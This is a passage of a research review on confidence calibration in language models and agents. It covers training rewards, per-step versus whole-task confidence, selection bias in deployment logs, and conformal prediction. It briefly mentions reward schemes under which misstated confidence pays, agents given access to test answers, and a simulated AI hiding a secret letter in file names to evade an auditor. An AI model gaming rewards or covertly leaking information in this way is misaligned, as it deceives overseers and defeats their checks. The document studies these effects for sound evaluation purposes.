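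The target for the confidence is the average of this answer's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same problem. The score lets the model learn to tell good attempts from bad ones, and the share is a steadier measure of how hard the problem is.

The table gives averages over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy, right-or-wrong reward | Accuracy, RLCR | Accuracy, DCPO | ECE, RLCR | ECE, DCPO |
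|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.1% | 10.6% | 14.1% | 0.334 | 0.315 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.3% | 59.8% | 64.5% | 0.140 | 0.135 |

In all three models, DCPO matched the accuracy of training with the right-or-wrong reward, while RLCR lost about 4 points. Calibration was nearly the same with either method. Separate rewards therefore seem to protect accuracy more than they improve calibration.

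Part of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy comes from having to state a confidence at all. When Qwen3-8B, trained with the right-or-wrong reward, also had to state its confidence, its accuracy fell from 60.4% to 57.4%. RLCR beat that model on three of the five test sets and trailed it only on the two years of AIME. DCPO still did better, reaching 60.8% while stating its confidence.

Ma and colleagues also tested DCPO without separating the rewards. Accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258. This test is better evidence for separating the rewards than the comparison with RLCR, because RLCR also uses a different measure of error.

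A weakness of DCPO is that its confidence reward uses the absolute distance between the stated confidence and a target, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts and can't tell which ones succeeded. The target is 0.8 after a right answer and 0.3 after a wrong one. The average distance is smallest at the more common target, so the model does best to state 80%. With squared distance, the best report would be 60%. Keeping DCPO's confidence reward separate but using squared distance would make the honest report optimal without weakening the reward for solving hard problems.

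### Confidence in the decision word

Software that sorts messages or repair reports often measures a model's confidence by the probability of its chosen label rather than by a number the model writes. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) studies how training affects this probability in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice common-sense questions and judged whether messages were safe.

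Before training, the model generated 64 reasoned answers to each question. In at least 94% of these samples, it gave its final label a probability above 99%, whether or not the label was right. Reinforcement learning can only make some of a model's existing outputs more likely, and this model had hardly any outputs with moderate confidence to reinforce.

To find out why, they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that had led to a different label on another question. The model switched to the new label in 92% to 100% of cases, usually still giving it a probability close to 1. They conclude that the label only reflects the conclusion of the reasoning and carries no information about the model's uncertainty.

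The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is slightly overstated. Even when a label follows the reasoning, its probability can differ slightly between sound and doubtful arguments. In the HotpotQA experiment by Damani and colleagues, the probability of the answer's text after reasoning had an AUROC of 0.72, higher than RLCR's, although its ECE was 0.36. Those answers were free text rather than fixed labels, but their probabilities clearly contained some information about which answers were right.

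Yaldiz and colleagues corrected the overconfidence by training the label separately from the reasoning. They rewarded the reasoning as usual. For the label, training pushes its probability towards 100% if it is right, and pushes the probabilities of all the labels towards an even split if it is wrong. The table compares this method with GRPO alone and with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to give the correct label without reasoning. The results are for the 8-billion-parameter model, with ECE in percentage points.

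| Question set | Accuracy, supervised | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, corrected | ECE, supervised | ECE, GRPO | ECE, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 81.3% | 83.8% | 82.4% | 6.0 | 14.8 | 10.6 |
| OpenBookQA (new) | 91.8% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 4.3 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.1% | 88.8% | 88.5% | 3.9 | 10.7 | 7.1 |
| XSTest (new) | 86.8% | 86.2% | 88.7% | 6.8 | 13.5 | 6.4 |

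The correction lowered ECE on every set with little or no loss of accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning still gave better calibration on the two sets the models had trained on. It applies the logarithmic score directly to the labels, and it can't encourage deliberate mistakes because it always trains the model towards the correct label.

The correction can't produce perfect calibration even if training works exactly as intended. If a label is right with probability $p$ and there are $K$ options, the best probability under this training is

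$$p + \frac{1-p}{K}.$$

For a safe-or-unsafe decision that is right 70% of the time, this gives a reported confidence of 85%. The figure is too high because the even split still gives a wrong label half the probability. A hospital using two labels could correct this by converting a reported $r$ to $2r - 1$, but only if training had reached the optimum. Fitting a correction to past cases would be safer.

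### Small models against larger ones

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with the averaged reward, which is the same as RLCR's. They compared it with much larger models on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. The calibration error here is a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't use bins. The last column is the Brier score each model would get if it always stated its average accuracy as its confidence.

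| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score from stating average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 29% | 0.72 | 0.632 | 0.599 | 0.206 |
| Qwen3-4B, right-or-wrong reward | 36% | 0.79 | 0.560 | 0.518 | 0.231 |
| Qwen3-4B, averaged reward | 40% | 0.90 | 0.177 | 0.161 | 0.239 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 0.70 | 0.431 | 0.387 | 0.248 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.71 | 0.160 | 0.208 | 0.218 |

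The small model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones far better than GPT-5's did, with no loss of accuracy. GPT-5's reports were hardly more useful than stating 68% confidence every time. However, the small model was trained on mathematics with this exact reward, while the larger models were only prompted to state their confidence.

Wu and colleagues emphasise a different measure, the gain in the ratio of right to wrong answers when software withholds answers whose confidence is below a threshold, averaged over all thresholds. The small model scored 0.80 on this measure and GPT-5 scored 0.21. These scores are logarithms. If they are natural logarithms, the small model's ratio rose from about 0.65 right answers per wrong one to 1.5, and GPT-5's rose from 2.1 to 2.6. The small model gained more from abstaining, but GPT-5 would still have given users fewer wrong answers for every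 right one.

They also trained the model to state a confidence for each step of a solution, although they could grade only the final answer. When they multiplied the step confidences, the model could overstate its confidence in every step, since ten steps at 80% each give a reasonable 11% for a wrong solution. When they used the lowest step confidence instead, the model had to give at least one step a low confidence to express doubt about the solution. With GPT-5 judging the individual steps, the AUROC was 0.79 for the lowest confidence and 0.74 for the product, up from 0.62 before training.

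### Transfer to new tasks

The studies in the table measured how well calibration carried over to questions unlike those in training. DCPO is missing because Ma and colleagues trained and tested it within one subject at a time.

| Method and training data | Accuracy, right-or-wrong reward | Accuracy, new method | Calibration error, trained task | Calibration error, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
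| RLCR, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 (six sets) |
| RLCR, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 (five sets) |
| Averaged reward, mathematics | 36.1% | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.46 (SimpleQA) |
| Corrected label, CommonsenseQA | 83.8% | 82.4% | 0.11 | 0.02 (OpenBookQA) |
| Corrected label, OpenAI Moderation | 88.8% | 88.5% | 0.07 | 0.06 (XSTest) |

These rows can't be used to rank the methods. The corrected label seems to transfer best, but its new tasks closely resembled the old ones, with the same format and similar or easier questions. Moving from mathematics to obscure facts is a much bigger change. The models, sources of confidence and versions of ECE also differ. The only direct comparison between combined and separate rewards is in the DCPO paper, which used its own settings for RLCR. Damani and colleagues used 32 attempts per question instead of eight, left out part of the reward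 rescaling, and found almost no loss of accuracy.

Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a skill that transfers even where a model lacks knowledge. On SimpleQA, their model was right 5.8% of the time, and its calibration error of 0.459 implies that it stated roughly 50% confidence on average. That error was close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451 but well above Grok-4's 0.307 and GPT-5's 0.098. The model's Brier score was 0.341, while stating 6% confidence every time would have scored about 0.05.

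Some ability to rank answers did carry over from mathematics, the only subject covered in training. The model's AUROC on SimpleQA rose from 0.56 before training to 0.70 afterwards. The *critic*, a second network that learns during training to predict an attempt's reward, showed a sharper contrast between calibration and ranking. It had the lowest calibration error on BeyondAIME, 0.061, and one of the highest on SimpleQA, 0.665, yet its AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.73.

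## Checking confidence in deployed agents

An agent that orders a part for a broken lift might look up the model number, check the stock list, ask a supplier for a price, fill in an order and book an engineer. It may not learn whether it got any of this right until the engineer opens the box. If the task takes ten such steps, and each succeeds independently with probability 0.95, the whole task succeeds with probability

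$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

The agent could truthfully state 95% confidence at every step and still fail at two tasks in five.

### Confidence in a step and in the whole task

An agent's confidence can refer to its next step, to the whole task before it starts, to the task from its current position, or to the finished result. The lift order takes ten steps, each with a 95% chance of working, so the agent's confidence before the first step should be 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. If it then confirms that the first five steps worked, its confidence should rise to 0.95⁵, or 77%. If it can't tell whether those steps worked, its confidence should stay at 60%. It should still be 60% at the end of a run with no checks, even if the run seemed to go smoothly.

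Multiplying the steps also assumes that they succeed or fail independently. Suppose two steps both rely on a stock list that is up to date half the time, and each works only when the list is. Reporting 50% for each step is perfectly calibrated. The product is 25%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time. If the second step instead worked only when the first failed, the product would still be 25% and the task would never succeed. Lin and colleagues use a similar example to show that calibrated confidence in each step doesn't determine the right confidence in the task. For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the chance that both succeed is

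$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Multiplying an agent's success rates at each step can underestimate its chance of avoiding errors over many steps. One test of this used ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to finish a chore by typing commands. A step counts as wrong if it lengthens the shortest remaining route to the goal, which a planning program calculates. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of getting through them without an error, but the actual figure was 62%. Over 50 steps, the product was 14% and the actual figure was 27%.

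Multiplying an agent's stated confidences together can cause the opposite error. When Qwen2.5-32B answered chains of four unrelated questions, its expected calibration error rose from 0.16–0.20 for single answers to 0.36–0.53 for the whole chain. Lin and colleagues detected a correlation between errors in only one of four conditions. That correlation was weak (0.09) and could be due to chance, and even there the model's overconfidence in single answers mattered about ten times as much as the correlation.

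### Forecasts that don't keep up with events

Lin and colleagues propose a protocol in which an agent states, at every step of a task, the probability that the task will succeed. The researchers then compare the average forecast with the success rate separately for each step and keep the sign of the difference, so that overconfidence late in a task can't cancel underconfidence early on.

The first test used Qwen2.5-32B on 300 HotpotQA questions, with a limit of six steps. The agent's forecasts of success were 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. The success rate fell from 66% for all attempts to 13% for the 15 still running at step six. From these figures, we can work out that the average forecast fell only from about 49% to 45%, so it hardly reflected the lower chance of success in attempts that ran that long.

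The table gives the average forecast minus the success rate, in percentage points.

| Agent and task | Tasks completed | Error in early steps | Error in late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +30 | +83 |

All four agents were more overconfident late in the task, although Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 forecasts. For Qwen2.5-32B, correcting the forecasts with a single curve fitted to all steps lowered the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late errors almost unchanged.

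On ALFWorld, the step number alone predicted success better than the agents' own forecasts did. Its AUROC was 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B's attempts and 0.77 for Llama's, while the forecasts had AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.29. Llama's 0.29 means that it tended to be more confident in attempts that failed than in those that succeeded, so an operator who stepped in when its confidence was low would have tended to interrupt attempts that were going to succeed.

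Both agents were underconfident about single steps throughout ALFWorld, but in the late stages they were badly overconfident about the task as a whole. An operator therefore can't judge one kind of confidence by checking the other.

In attempts that contained an error, the first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama. The agents' average confidence in the step containing that error was 86% and 84% respectively, so a rule that paused them when confidence fell below 80% would probably have missed many of these errors. In about six in ten cases, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, but no more than one in ten of these attempts succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the steps the agents used up repairing the damage.

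### Tools that raise or lower confidence

An agent learns about its progress mostly from the output of its tools, and some tools may make it overconfident. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B in three settings: without tools, with a tool it was prompted to use, and after reinforcement learning with that tool. The table shows the model's average confidence in its answers to questions it got wrong in all three settings.

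| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, prompted | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (real search queries) | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Running code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 | Running code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 | Running code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Xuan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. This is plausible, but the search tool was tested on general facts and the code tool on mathematics, so the subject could also explain the difference. Testing both tools on the same questions would separate the two explanations. The code tool reduced overconfidence, but the model was still about 90% confident in answers that were all wrong.

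### Estimating confidence from a whole run

Developers can estimate an agent's confidence from the record of its actions instead of asking the agent for it. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) calculated 48 features from the token probabilities in a run. The features include how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, its values at the first and last steps, and the number of steps. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate the probability of success from these features. They chose this simple model because labelled runs are expensive, and larger neural networks gave unstable results with only a few hundred of them.

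The method was tested on eight sets of tasks with models including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The table compares the method with verbal confidence and with the last step's token probabilities after temperature scaling.

| Tasks | ECE, verbal | ECE, last step | ECE, whole run | AUROC, verbal | AUROC, last step | AUROC, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
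| GPQA (expert science) | 0.454 | 0.139 | 0.102 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.436 | 0.031 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, nearly all of the improvement came from lowering the average confidence, since the ranking of runs hardly changed. A transfer test supports this. When the researchers trained the method on MMLU-Pro and applied it to the exam, the ranking carried over almost perfectly (AUROC stayed at 0.64), but the level of confidence was wrong for the new tasks (ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.504). A hospital that adopts someone else's calibrator should therefore expect to correct its confidence level using the hospital's own outcomes.

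Zhang and colleagues also trained a general version on seven datasets and tested it on an eighth, GAIA, whose tasks require planning and tools. Its ECE was better than that of a version trained on GAIA (0.118 against 0.142), but its AUROC was worse (0.65 against 0.69). Its Brier score of 0.245 was only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time. They describe it as a potential universal reliability layer for agents, which is more than these results support.

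Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, adapted the usual confidence methods for single answers so that they apply to whole runs. They tested five models, from GPT-4o-mini to MiniMax-M3, on four sets of 50 to 200 tasks, such as helping a simulated airline or shop customer. The table gives the average AUROC for each kind of method, using the best version for each combination of model and task set.

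| Method | Extra work per task | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the actions | None | 0.63 |
| The model assesses its own run | One call | 0.69 |
| Similarity of actions across repeated runs | Three more runs | 0.71 |
| Similarity of final messages across repeated runs | Three more runs and a comparison model | 0.60 |
| Another model judges whether repeated runs had the same outcome | Three more runs and three judgements | 0.69 |

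These averages are too high, because picking the best version after seeing the results favours versions that did well by chance. The averages for token probabilities are probably the most inflated, since that method had the most versions. Any fixed version could also fail badly. With GPT-4o-mini, confidence at the least confident step had an AUROC of 0.72 on shop tasks and 0.24 on telecom tasks. Of 240 combinations of token-based method, model and task set, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5.

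The self-assessment is a reasonable first choice for a hospital because it needs only one extra call. Repeated runs require a safe copy of the hospital's systems, because four runs on the live systems could order the same part four times. All of these scores come from completed runs, so they don't show whether stopping an agent midway would have prevented any harm.

### Training on how the task turned out

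Developers can also train an agent's confidence directly on the eventual result. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had Qwen2.5-7B state at every step the probability that the current attempt would succeed. If $c$ is that confidence and $Y$ is 1 for eventual success and 0 for failure, the main reward for the confidence is

$$1 - (c-Y)^2 .$$

Four versions of this training on ALFWorld lowered ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of the improvement came from learning how rare success is. The agent completed about 20% of tasks, but failed attempts took more steps, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that stated 5.7% confidence at every step would get a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

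Results from the first three steps are better evidence that the agent learned something useful. AUROC on those steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and found no detectable improvement in the agents' ability to tell them apart. The agents had learned only to recognise which tasks they would fail. Such an agent could help a hospital decide which jobs to hand over at the start, but not when to interrupt one already under way. In a second game environment, TextWorld, the agent got better at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task, but only in the early steps.

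Xuan and colleagues trained search agents with a reward for the answer and its confidence together. RLCR, which subtracts the squared error from the reward for a right answer, cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on NQ from 43% to 22%, although Damani and colleagues had found almost no loss on single answers. Because RLCR offers little reward for solving a problem when the stated confidence is low, Xuan and colleagues gave right answers a larger reward. If their two calibration weights both equal β, their reward simplifies to

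$$(1+\beta)\,y - \beta(q-y)^2,$$

where $q$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is RLCR's reward with more weight on being right. If the weights differ, stating the true probability no longer earns the most.

With this reward, accuracy rose to 46% and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.30. But on both training sets, all three models tested still had worse Brier scores than if they had always stated their average accuracy. On SimpleQA, which they hadn't trained on, all three had better Brier scores than this baseline.

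### Outcomes that never reach the log

If a hospital's agent acts only above a confidence threshold, the hospital's log of past cases usually contains outcomes only for the cases above that threshold, which limits how well the log can be used to check the agent. Suppose a wrong action loses four times what a right one gains (λ = 4), so the threshold is 0.8. The agent handles the reports it rates at 85% or 95% and passes the rest to staff, who never check what it would have done.

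| Stated confidence | Reports | Who handled them | Right actions in the log | Right actions if someone had checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | Agent | 376 (94%) | 376 (94%) |
| 85% | 300 | Agent | 261 (87%) | 261 (87%) |
| 75% | 200 | Staff | No record | 170 (85%) |
| 65% | 100 | Staff | No record | 60 (60%) |

The agent appears well calibrated in the log, where it was right in 637 of 700 cases (91%) and its average confidence was also 91%. But its proposals at 75% confidence would have been right 85% of the time, which is above the threshold. Acting on them would have gained an average of 0.85 − 4 × 0.15 = 0.25 points each, or 50 points in total. Keeping the log for longer wouldn't help the hospital discover this, because the agent never acts on those reports.

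The hospital can correct this by having staff check a random 10% of the held-back proposals. If the sample matches the true rates, they check 20 proposals at 75% confidence and find 17 right, and check ten at 65% and find six right. Each checked proposal stands for ten, so the estimated accuracy over all reports is

$$\frac{637 + 10 \times (17 + 6)}{1000} = 86.7\%.$$

Twenty cases aren't enough to justify moving the threshold. With 17 right out of 20, a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 64% to 95%. If the rate stayed at 85%, the hospital would need about 250 checks to raise the lower end of the interval to 80%. If the table covers one month, that would take about a year at 20 checks a month, but only two and a half months if staff checked half of the reports with 75% confidence. The hospital can check more cases near the threshold as long as it weights the results to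 compensate. For example, where it checks half of the proposals, each one checked should count as two.

The sample has to be random, because staff who check only proposals that look odd will probably find more errors than are typical. Above the threshold, outcomes will also be missing for any actions that staff cancel. Lenders have long faced the same problem, because they see repayments only from the applicants they accept.

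The same gap can occur within a single task. If an agent stops whenever its confidence falls, its log will contain few outcomes at low confidence late in a task. Lin and colleagues recommend switching off this stopping rule during an evaluation or correcting for the cases it removes. A hospital should switch it off only in a simulation or where mistakes are harmless.

### A procedure for checking an agent

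The hospital could check its agent in six steps.

1. Record each confidence figure before anyone knows the outcome, along with the proposed action, the model version and the prompt. The record should state whether the figure refers to a step or to the whole task.
2. Collect outcomes for all the cases where the agent acted and for a random sample of those it held back.
3. Check calibration near the threshold first. With a threshold of 80%, the cases between 70% and 90% matter most, because an error there changes what the agent does. A good average over all cases can hide a bad one in this range.
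4. Calculate the total gain or loss at several thresholds, using the hospital's own costs. In the example, acting at 85% confidence and above earns 385 points. Including the reports at 75% raises this to 435, and including those at 65% lowers it to 335.
5. Give an interval with every result, and count tasks rather than steps. The 954 forecasts from Qwen2.5-32B came from only 300 tasks, and all the forecasts in one task share an outcome.
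6. Repeat the check whenever the model, prompt, tools or kind of work changes. The hospital can first run the new version on stored cases without letting it act.

High thresholds require a lot of evidence. If an agent makes no errors in $n$ independent cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true error rate is about 3/$n$. To support a threshold of 99%, the hospital would need about 300 cases in a row without an error.

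A check of an agent's confidence should also compare it with a simple alternative, such as a prediction from the step number. The comparison must use only information available at the time of the prediction. When Lin and colleagues based the simple prediction on each run's total length as well, its AUROC on HotpotQA rose from 0.56 to 0.65, but nobody knows that length until the run ends.

### Conformal prediction

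*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose the hospital's system gives a probability to each repair team, and the hospital wants the set to include the right team at least 90% of the time. The hospital takes 99 past reports and scores each one as 1 minus the probability the system gave to the right team. It then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new report contains every team with a probability of at least 0.15.

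The guarantee requires the old and new reports to be *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of them would be equally likely. The new report's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 old and new scores. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the right team. The guarantee holds even if the system's probabilities are badly calibrated, although worse probabilities usually lead to larger sets.

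The 90% is an average over all reports and doesn't apply to every kind. If nine reports in ten are routine and their sets include the right team 95% of the time, the rate for the rest can be as low as 45% and the average will still be 90%.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to the subset of cases an agent chooses to act on. Suppose it acts only when the set contains a single team, which happens in 60 reports out of 100. If the ten sets that miss the right team are all among those 60, the agent sends the wrong team one time in six. To guarantee an error rate for the agent's actions, a hospital needs a method designed for that purpose.

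The guarantee fails when new cases differ from old ones, for example after a model update or in the first cold week of winter. It also fails if the 99 past reports include only those the agent acted on. Lin and colleagues note that successive steps in one agent's run aren't exchangeable either, because each depends on what came before. Giving each task a single score avoids that problem if the tasks are exchangeable. Some versions of the method adjust the size of the sets as errors come in, but this requires knowing the outcomes, which a hospital may not have for the cases its agent holds back.

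### Tests with exactly known probabilities

A single real case can't show whether 86% was the right confidence, because it turns out only one way. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using programs to simulate peer review, company defaults and an AI system leaking a secret letter. Each program produces a short text that leaves out some of the facts, and the simulation's rules determine the exact probability of the outcome.

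In the leak simulation, for example, an AI system names its files with a run of random letters. In half of the cases it hides the secret letter at a fixed position. An auditor who knows only that the secret is one of $m$ letters finds one of them there. If the system is leaking, this always happens, and otherwise it happens by chance in $m$ cases out of 26. The probability of a leak is therefore

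$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + (1/2)(m/26)} = \frac{26}{26+m},$$

which is 76.5% when $m$ is 8.

Dai and colleagues gave 16 models 25 example texts with their outcomes and asked for probabilities on new cases. They scored each answer by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probability, where 0 is perfect. Stating 70% when the true probability is 86% scores 0.07, and stating 50% scores 0.29. Of the three simulations, GPT-5.6 Terra did best on peer review and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best on the other two. Cheaper decision models often gave the best results for their price.

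Adding more examples to the prompt didn't always help. On peer review, going from no examples to 50 improved the average score of the decision model Jev from 0.248 to 0.203, but worsened GPT-5.6 Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411. A developer who adds examples should therefore check the probabilities again.

The benchmark can also be used to test the calibration measures. When Dai and colleagues treated the true probabilities as a model's reports, the estimated calibration error was still above zero at every sample size they tried, because outcomes vary by chance. In ten fair coin flips, for example, the share of heads differs from 50% by an average of 12 percentage points, even though a forecast of 50% is exactly right. A small measured error in a small sample may therefore be due to chance alone.

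They also gave some agents access to the test answers. Those agents could reach perfect accuracy by looking up the answers, but their decisions were worse than the best possible from the text when judged against the true probabilities. The simulations use fixed sentence templates and invented rules, so a model that scores well on them may not be calibrated on a hospital's repair reports.

### What developers ask for and how people read it

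Developers publish guidance on how their models should express uncertainty, but this guidance doesn't show how well the models follow it. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to acknowledge uncertainty where it matters and not to convey more or less confidence than it has. For autonomous work, Anthropic advises particular caution before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile.

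OpenAI's Model Spec has ranked outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge, so a developer also has to decide how good or bad each outcome is. If the five outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points, the model should answer confidently above a 50% chance of being right and say nothing below it, and it never has a reason to hedge. If a confident wrong answer loses 4 points instead, the model should hedge between 50% and 75%.

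Published calibration results are much rarer than such guidance, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found in their review of developers' reports.

In a February 2026 study of its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic reported that on the most complex tasks, the agent paused for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This suggests that the agent responds to difficulty, but it doesn't show whether the agent paused when it would otherwise have made a mistake. Finding out would require checking a random sample of the cases in which it carried on.

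When a person makes the final decision, the wording of the confidence report matters too. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from an AI system. When the system's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. An impersonal phrase, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect.

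In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers more accurately. A hospital that shows staff a confidence figure should therefore also test which answers they accept, because a long, fluent explanation may still lead them to accept too many answers marked 60%, even when that figure is calibrated.
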